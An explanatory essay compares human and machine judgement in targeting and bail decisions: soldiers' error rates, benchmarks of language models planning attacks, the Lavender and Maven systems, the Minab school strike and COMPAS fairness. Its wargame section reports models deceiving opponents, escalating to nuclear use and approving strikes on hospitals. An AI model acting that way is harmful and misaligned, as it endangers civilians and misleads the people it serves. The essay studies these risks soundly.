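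Petrov's account is not very reassuring about humans in general. Thirty years later he told the BBC that he had never been certain the warning was false. He also said that his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, it was lucky that he was on duty that night.

### What soldiers and police have to pass

Armies and police forces test shooting much more precisely than judgement. In the US Army's basic rifle test, as Head and colleagues describe it, soldiers fire 40 shots at pop-up targets and are graded on how many they hit. In the fatigue experiment, 68 percent of the soldiers reported the top grade, but the group still made decision errors about a third of the time even when rested. Range scores are a poor guide even to accuracy in real shootings, where police hit the target with only 14 to 38 percent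 of their shots, compared with almost 90 percent in annual tests, according to figures that Baldwin and colleagues cite.

Training does include judgement. Soldiers study the rules of engagement and discuss example cases. Denver's police recruits spend 72 hours on practical weapons training, and officers must requalify every quarter. They practise on silhouettes that may or may not be armed, on interactive videos, and in mock searches where actors shoot back with painful but harmless ammunition. Nearly every major police and military academy runs exercises in which actors shoot back, but Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, say there is little standardisation and no accepted best practice.

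Biggs and colleagues recorded individual mistakes on a military close-combat course. Of 24 trainees, six fired on an unarmed role player who behaved aggressively, and two fired on a passive one. Fewer did so after the training. Such an exercise can identify someone who needs more practice, but it can't provide that person's error rate, because a trainee who would wrongly shoot one unarmed person in three still has a 44 percent chance of meeting two and shooting neither.

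The Denver experiment recorded 100 decisions per officer, enough to estimate each officer's error rate at least roughly. But the researchers promised that nobody could identify anyone's score and that commanders would not learn who had taken part. They may have needed that promise to get volunteers, and it also prevented the department from finding out which of its officers made the most mistakes.

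The published tests and studies do not show any army or police force requiring individuals to stay below a measured rate of mistaking harmless people for hostile ones. Some forces may keep such figures privately.

Other professions are only partly better at testing judgement. American airline pilots return regularly to a simulator, where an examiner makes them handle emergencies such as an engine failure. The pilots pass or fail and get no error rate, but the examiner sees them do the difficult part of the job. Doctors sit examinations and work for years under supervision, yet most can practise for decades without anyone calculating how often their diagnoses are right. Breast screening is an exception, because American rules require clinics to follow up suspicious mammograms, compare them with the biopsy results and review each radiologist's record at least once a year. An army could review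 its checkpoint records every year in the same way.

### Is it fair to call them untested?

A sergeant might reasonably object that his soldiers have been tested. The army turned some applicants away and trained the others for months. He has seen the guard at Cocu's checkpoint tired, bored and frightened, and would not have put him there if he panicked easily. Some of the training probably works. Officers in the Correll study who had done more mock searches with live actors were somewhat better at telling armed men from unarmed ones, though no other kind of training made a detectable difference. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* cites evidence that elite officers, when they correctly shoot an armed suspect, increasingly fix their eyes on what is in his hand.

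Commanders also know roughly how human guards go wrong, because people have stood guard for thousands of years. They have no such experience with a new AI system, which might fail in ways that no person would, and at every checkpoint on the same day. If neither the guard nor the AI has a measured error rate, this experience is a good reason to prefer the guard.

A commander cannot tell from an average how good a particular guard is. Individuals differ more at spotting weapons than at spotting lies. In the faster Denver test, an officer one standard deviation better than average would have made errors on roughly 7 percent of the trials he answered, and an officer one standard deviation worse on roughly 22 percent, though some of that spread is chance. A sergeant who has never seen his soldiers face a real attacker may not know which of them are more accurate.

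People also learn little from a long record of judgements if nobody checks them. The people who followed Ahmadi's car had training, supervisors and a full working day to watch it, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake nearly three weeks later, after journalists had traced the driver and his employer. Without the journalists' work, the military might have counted the strike that killed him as a correct judgement of intent.

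## What has happened when AI systems helped judge targets, in simulations and in war?

Researchers can describe past conflicts in writing and ask a language model what it would attack. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way in March, using 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945 with the names of countries and places removed. Each model had to draft a plan as the commander of one side. The situations give the model a reason to break the law, such as a valuable target beside a hospital or an enemy sheltering behind civilians.

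To score legality, three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist, for instance, compares the expected military advantage with the expected harm to civilians. Three language models then judged each plan against the checklists by majority vote. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its plans met. Five of the nine models tested could also reason at length before answering, and they took the test both with and without doing so.

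| Model | Compliance score | Score when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | not tested |

The bottom three models are small enough to run on a laptop, and the weakest broke the law at 69 percent of the points where the law constrained it. These models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The best models mostly erred on less clear-cut questions, such as whether an attack would do too much harm for what it gained. The gap between small and large models matters because a weapon that has lost its radio link can't consult a large model in a data centre.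 Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to a quarter of its size cut its score to 7.5 percent, and the compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to decide. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 Mini date from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

The plans were marked by Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which were also being tested. Li and colleagues compared their marking with the verdicts of human experts on 27 plans. The percentages they give imply that 13 were lawful and 14 were not. Claude passed all the lawful plans but failed to flag two of the unlawful ones, so the true violation rates could be a little higher than the table implies. The gap of three or four points between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much.

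Li and colleagues think that most violations happen because a model fails to notice a legal constraint rather than ignoring one it has noticed. Their main evidence is that models that mentioned more constraints also respected more, but large models would probably do both better than tiny ones anyway. The gains from reasoning are better evidence, because they come from comparing each model with itself, with and without reasoning. Models that reasoned first often wrote out a check that the target was not a protected site. The reminder that helped models remember what Mary knew about her mouldy chips may have worked in a similar way.

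In another part of the study, the researchers deleted sentences from the descriptions and scored the plans' tactical quality from 0 to 1. Claude scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40 percent of it missing and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Contradictory reports lowered scores more than missing text did, and Claude scored 0.48 when such reports replaced 40 percent of the information. Models that no longer had details about the terrain or nearby civilians often just compared the numbers of troops. They didn't become more cautious or ask for more information.

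That would be a bad habit in a checkpoint guard, who never has all the information. But the marking scheme gave points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing the attack and protecting one's own troops, so a model that asked for more information might also have scored badly. People also plan worse with half a briefing, but nobody gave them this test, so we can't tell whether their scores would have dropped less.

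### Models at war with each other

Researchers need to observe a model over many turns, not just a single plan, to see whether it becomes more violent as a conflict drags on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now superseded, play countries in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

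The simulation also scored attacks for the civilian casualties they might cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with one question per scenario would miss this change. Drinkall does not treat any decision as objectively correct or claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave.

In *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study now mostly of historical interest, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame with 214 national security experts about a crisis between the United States and China, then had models of the GPT-4 generation simulate the teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive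 sociopaths made no significant difference.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs and sometimes deliberately deceived each other. Nearly all the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and no model ever gave in. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

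Payne's models therefore showed some skill at reading an opponent, but this did not make them peaceful. The skill may even have worsened the escalation, since threats that both sides found credible tended to speed up the conflict. But the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and people are also more willing to launch nuclear weapons in a game than in real life.

Of these four studies, only Lamparth's had people play the same scenarios as the models. It compared their choices with the models' but had no standard for judging which were right. None of the four studies tests the hardest part of a checkpoint guard's job, which is working out who is an enemy. The text gives the model that information, for example by mentioning "enemy fighters in the market", and the model decides only how to respond.

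### Gaza

News reports from real wars use "AI" for several kinds of system. Most are decision-support systems, whose suggestions a person has to approve, and most are not language models. Some use machine vision to pick out objects such as vehicles in images. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview that the Pentagon's Maven began by classifying objects in drone footage and later became a digital map of the battlefield. Other software rates people by their phone records. An LLM's performance on stories about false beliefs is almost no evidence about either kind of system.

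The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an Israeli system for rating people, in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the score, as did changing phones often. At its peak, the list of suspects had up to 37,000 names. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes the system as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence.

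According to Abraham's sources, the army approved Lavender for wide use after officers checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. The people wrongly named included police officers, rescue workers and relatives of militants, who communicated in ways similar to militants, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

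Another problem with the 90 percent figure is that it is the share of names on the list with some link to Hamas, whereas the ICRC's test for members of an armed group is whether their continuous function is to fight. One source said that the army had trained the system partly on data about employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The figure also doesn't show how many fighters the system missed, or how often officers were right when they chose the names themselves. Abraham's article doesn't give the officers' accuracy, so we can't tell whether Lavender was an improvement. It was if officers working alone were right 80 percent of the time, but if they were right 98 percent of the time, Lavender was wrong five times as often as they were.

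Better identification would not have prevented all of the deaths. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and that it often bombed suspects at home with their families. If they are right, people set that limit, and it would have applied even if the list of suspects had contained no errors. The army says it assesses each strike individually.

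### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By then Maven, made by the American company Palantir, could do more than label objects in drone footage. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It also worked out which unit was best placed to strike a target, and drafted plans that specified routes and weapons.

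Claude was part of Maven, but reports differ on what it did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if officers turned the points of interest into targets. That step would then require much of the judgement, and neither account explains who carried it out or how carefully.

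The Decoder also cites a count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the war. If each review took an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require 125 people working full eight-hour shifts. The same article mentions warnings that the military had underfunded human review of lethal decisions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

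### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iran puts the death toll at 168 or more. The Trump administration first blamed Iran for the strike without offering evidence, as *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026) notes.

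The origin of the mistake is fairly well established. The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry, and the military used seven-year-old images. The Decoder takes these details from reporting by the *Los Angeles Times* and *The New York Times*.

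There is also good evidence that people trusted the software too much. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven was one of a series of preventable failures. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

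It is much less clear whether any software judged the school to be a military target. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But "recommended" could mean that the software weighed the evidence and chose the building, or only that it copied an old database entry onto a list of possible strikes, a mistake that software with no ability to judge targets could also make.

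Claude's part is also uncertain, and it may have had none. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed human error. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because relying too much on a machine is a human error.

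Nobody has said publicly how long a person looked at this target, or whether anyone did the optional check of the intelligence behind it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

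The attack depended on a judgement about what the building was, not about anyone's intentions. Even a machine that judged intent perfectly would have made the same mistake if it had relied on the database, so tests of whether a model understands people would not have revealed the danger.

### A ship and its cargo

That same spring, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

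The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which spread through the military. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

The second use of AI may have been more dangerous than the first. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows it came from an AI and may doubt it. The same claim in the usual report format looks like the judgment of a trained analyst who has weighed the evidence, so it could mislead even an officer who is sceptical of AI. A second report based on the first would then look like independent confirmation, and the reader would count the same evidence twice.

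Human checking worked in this case, though only just in time. It worked because the officials looked at the evidence itself rather than the summary. Nobody knows how often such checks fail, because a false report that nobody catches does not make the news. No one has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct. CNN found no single standard in the American military for verifying what AI systems produce.

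### Drones in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, a person formally approved each target. Some drones in Ukraine automate more of the attack, mainly because of jamming. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio and often loses the signal in the last few hundred metres. Manufacturers have therefore added small computers with machine vision. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and flies the drone into it even if the signal fails.

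Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This is a large military advantage, but the hit rate measures aim, not judgement. If the pilot picks the wrong target, the guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Other drones choose the target themselves. David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* in October 2023 that Ukrainian drones made by Saker had found and attacked targets without human help, on a small scale. The company said its software could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that also searches for and selects its own targets. Public accounts don't give the number of people these drones have killed or how often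 they chose the wrong target.

Saker's drones targeted vehicles such as tanks, which machine vision can recognise by shape and civilians rarely drive. This is close to the easy end of the range that Heller and Ramos describe. People on foot are much harder to judge. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones whose pilots saw them raise their hands and then guided them to Ukrainian lines. If the pilot has lost the signal and the software is tracking a human shape, it will not respond to raised hands unless someone has trained it to recognise them. Even a person who chose the target may therefore have no part in the last few seconds, when surrender is most likely.

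### Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

People who supervise a machine tend to accept its recommendations without checking them enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The standard military example is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet, based on how it was flying, as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar. The jet's identification signal was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

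The British inquiry found that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had dealt with recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the plane changed course. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that a battery had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

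Such mistakes were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine attacks by Iraqi ballistic missiles in the first 30 days of the war, and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken 1 in 1,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would usually have been wrong. There were far fewer accidents than that, partly because most flights never came near a Patriot battery.

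Human crews can make the same kind of mistake with other equipment. In December 2024, during a Houthi attack, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet it had identified as an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The recent appearance of several real missiles and drones may have contributed more to the crew's mistake than blind faith in software.

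Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also relied on the AI system more when the researchers described it as highly competent.

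The participants were members of the public, who risked nothing by being wrong, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real command post. But the pattern is worrying for armies, because a short course on AI might move a soldier from distrusting the system to trusting it too much.

In Gaza, some checks were reportedly too short for the officer's attitude to matter much. One of Abraham's sources said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. This check would not catch Lavender's typical mistakes, such as flagging a policeman or a militant's cousin. The officer said he had "zero added value as a human". The Israeli military says that its analysts must examine each target independently.

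At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. But more time would not have helped much in Minab because, as Semafor points out, reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the school was a military site. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who has new photographs and catches four in five of the mistakes will leave four wrong targets on the list. With only the software's old photographs, a reviewer will leave nearly all 20, however long he studies them.

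A reviewer may also have a sensible reason to become careless. If the machine is right nine times in ten, an officer who always agrees with it will also be right nine times in ten, and will save a lot of time. He'll learn that this is a bad policy only if somebody investigates the strikes afterwards and tells him about the errors. Israel reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's names before relying on it, but an officer can't learn from that one check how accurate his later decisions are.

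### Can the machines save lives?

These cases all describe what went wrong when AI was in use, but armies also killed civilians by mistake long before they had it. Supporters of military AI argue that many of those deaths came from poor information, which computers can improve. There is some evidence that poor information was to blame. *Off Target*, a Human Rights Watch investigation of the 2003 air war in Iraq, reports that American planes made 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, often using satellite phone signals that located them only to within about 100 metres. The bombs were precise, but they missed every leader and killed dozens of civilians.

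Minab is an even better example because the correct information already existed. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an analyst had written the note. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. Such a tool could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the other 990. Analysts would look closely at about 59 targets instead of 1,000 and would find nine of the ten mistakes.

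The remaining mistake would be among the 941 targets that the software had passed, and because of automation bias, probably nobody would look at those again. One mistake is better than ten, but a careful human review of every target might leave roughly none, if an army had the people and the time.

The WARBENCH study offers a little direct evidence that language models could help with such reviews. With the experts' checklist, Claude caught 12 of the 14 unlawful plans in the marking trial and objected to none of the 13 lawful ones. Without the checklist, it wrongly objected to two of the lawful plans and agreed with the experts less often overall. The trial covered only 27 plans, all written in clear prose, but checking a human's plan against a list is a much safer job for a model than drafting the plan.

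Central Command seems to agree that AI can be part of the solution. After Minab, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that Palantir has started to promote its products as a way to protect civilians. Neither has yet published figures showing that fewer civilians die as a result, and such figures would be hard to interpret if the number of strikes also changed.

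Much also depends on how armies use the time they save. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the claim that advanced AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds. A command that used to prepare 50 targets a day could still prepare 50 and spend the rest of the day checking them. If it prepared 1,000 instead, it would make twice as many mistakes as before, even with an error rate ten times lower.

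## What do bail, policing and border screening show about machine and human judgement?

Researchers have compared machine and human predictions far more thoroughly in criminal justice than in war, because the outcomes are better recorded. Courts usually learn whether a defendant they released came back for trial or committed another crime, while an army can rarely tell how many of its targets were mistakes.

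Predicting what someone will do is different from judging what he intends. A defendant may intend to come to court and then forget the date, and someone with no plans to steal may do it later when he runs out of money. A statistical tool can predict both from age and past arrests without representing anyone's beliefs or wishes. The checkpoint guard needs to know what a driver is trying to do now, and he can't infer much about that from the driver's age.

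But judges and guards both estimate a probability from limited evidence and must weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Judges may also predict conduct by reading intent, for example when a defendant threatens a witness in the corridor.

### Bail in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2018, using several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were supposed to base bail decisions on the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the charges and the defendant's record and age. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026) that the algorithm combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before.

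Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the algorithm's predictions could reduce missed court dates by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by up to 42 percent without more missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court.

These gains are estimates because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and jails 400. An algorithm would also jail 400, but it would jail 100 of the people the judge released and release 100 of the people he jailed. Court records show that 30 of the 100 people the judge released missed court, which jailing them would have prevented. No such records exist for the 100 he jailed. The algorithm's choices would lead to 20 fewer missed dates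 than the judge's if 10 of those 100 would have missed court, but 20 more if 50 would have.

The judge's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, which is known as the selective-labels problem. The jailed people might not have behaved like released people of the same age with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as things a judge can see and an algorithm can't. They also point out that a defendant's manner, or the judge's own tiredness, can mislead the judge.

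Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 do. The algorithm then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. All 900 were released, so there is a record of who missed court. If 50 of those 100 did, the algorithm's 800 releases include 85 people who missed court, compared with the strict judge's 112. The method only works if cases are assigned to judges at random, and it can't test the release of people whom even lenient judges would jail.

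An army that kills a suspected militant in his home faces a worse version of the same problem. It will never learn whether he would have attacked anyone, and it has no records from more lenient decision-makers to consult.

### Strangers against COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use, draws on 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison. It gives a score from 1 to 10, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that 8 and above counts as high risk. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether they would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. Neither figure is impressive. About 45 percent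 of the defendants in the data reoffended, so always answering "no" would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

The online participants had an advantage over judges because they learned after each guess whether it was correct, while a judge may wait months to learn what a defendant did, if he finds out at all. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and found that, under the original conditions, people again did about as well as the algorithms. The algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, and their lead was larger when people got no feedback.

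*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites an older review of 136 studies on health and behaviour, in which mechanical predictions were on average about 10 percent more accurate than human ones. However, the three studies of reoffending that measured accuracy found little difference.

Most risk tools in use are simple weighted checklists rather than anything like a modern AI system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 for telling people apart. Given one person who went on to misbehave and one who did not, a tool with such a score would rate the first as riskier 64 to 73 percent of the time. That is useful for deciding whom to remind about a court date, but it is far from reasonable certainty.

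### A trial with real defendants

The best evidence on whether such a score helps a judge comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score at the first hearing in randomly chosen cases. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. It comes with a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail.

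Randomisation helps with selective labels because both halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. If 120 released people reoffend in the half without the score and 110 in the half with it, the score must have led the judge to set bail for about ten more of the people who would have reoffended. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the judge's errors without knowing the total.

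Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (latest version September 2025). The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when he had not seen it, and in about 25 percent when he had. His decisions were no more accurate when he had seen it.

Replacing the judge with the score would probably have made things worse. A judge made the decision at every hearing in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for the PSA's errors, from the most to the least favourable assumption about the people whose behaviour nobody saw. Across that range, following the PSA would still clearly have meant requiring bail from more people who would not have reoffended. The judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail order does at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who then reoffends,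 a ratio of the same kind as *H*/*A* at the checkpoint. At lower ratios the data didn't show which was better, and the PSA wasn't clearly better at any ratio.

The researchers also tried a language model, Llama 3, and it was harsher than the judge too. But Llama 3 is an old model, and it had only the information that goes into the PSA, whereas the judge held a hearing. The result is a good reason not to give bail decisions to a model that has only a few facts about someone's record, but it is much weaker evidence about a current model with the whole file.

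The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), suggests that better predictions might not have helped much. It found new criminal activity in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. The decision matters far more at a checkpoint, since a shot usually stops the car, so greater accuracy there could save more lives.

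### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly rated as higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have been wrongly rated as low risk.

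A tool can produce this pattern even if it is equally accurate for both groups. In the invented example below, a label means exactly the same thing for both groups.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 380 |
| Labelled high risk | 500, of whom 350 reoffend (70%) | 200, of whom 140 reoffend (70%) |
| Labelled low risk | 500, of whom 150 reoffend (30%) | 800, of whom 240 reoffend (30%) |
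| Correct labels | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 620 (10%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 240 of 380 (63%) |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in group B. The reason is that the groups reoffend at different rates, and the following identity shows how the quantities are linked:

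false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *b* is the share of the group who reoffend, and *v* is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. If *b* differs between two groups but *v* is the same, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches no reoffenders. So someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The identity also applies to human judges, but people rarely notice because nobody calculates a judge's error rates.

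The shares may also be wrong. Courts know about arrests and convictions rather than crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will seem to reoffend more. The equivalent at a checkpoint would be a district where the soldiers' hand signal means something else. A system that was 95 percent accurate overall could still make most of its mistakes there.

### Predicting crime from a profile

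Police have used predictions about people who haven't been charged with anything. In 2013 Chicago police had a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated as most likely to be involved in a shooting, as victims or attackers. Jessica Saunders and colleagues reported in 2016 that being on the list did not change a person's chance of becoming a victim but made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Detectives may have used the list to look for suspects, in which case the arrests would make the list look accurate even if the people on it were no more dangerous than others with similar records.

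Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

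In effect, the Act distinguishes suspicion based on who a man is from suspicion based on what he has done. Police could not use a system that flags him only for his age, address and relatives, but they could use one to help analyse camera footage of him at the scene. The word "solely" may matter a great deal in practice, because a police force could argue that it also considered something else. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, so it would not stop an army from rating people as Lavender reportedly did.

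### Language models on the bench

More than 60 percent of the American federal judges who answered a 2025 survey had used generative AI in their work, though fewer than one in four did so weekly or daily, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI* (2026). Only 112 of the 502 judges contacted replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Using a chatbot to summarise a brief is also different from letting it decide the case.

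*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) had GPT-4o decide a mock appeal that 31 federal judges had ruled on in an earlier experiment. The appeal was by a commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Versions of the case differed in whether the commander regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the court, and in whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. When the ruling favoured upholding it but the commander was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 percent of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Sympathy did not change GPT-4o's decisions even when the researchers told it to take sympathy into account, and its decisions were closer to those of law students who had done the same experiment than to those of the judges.

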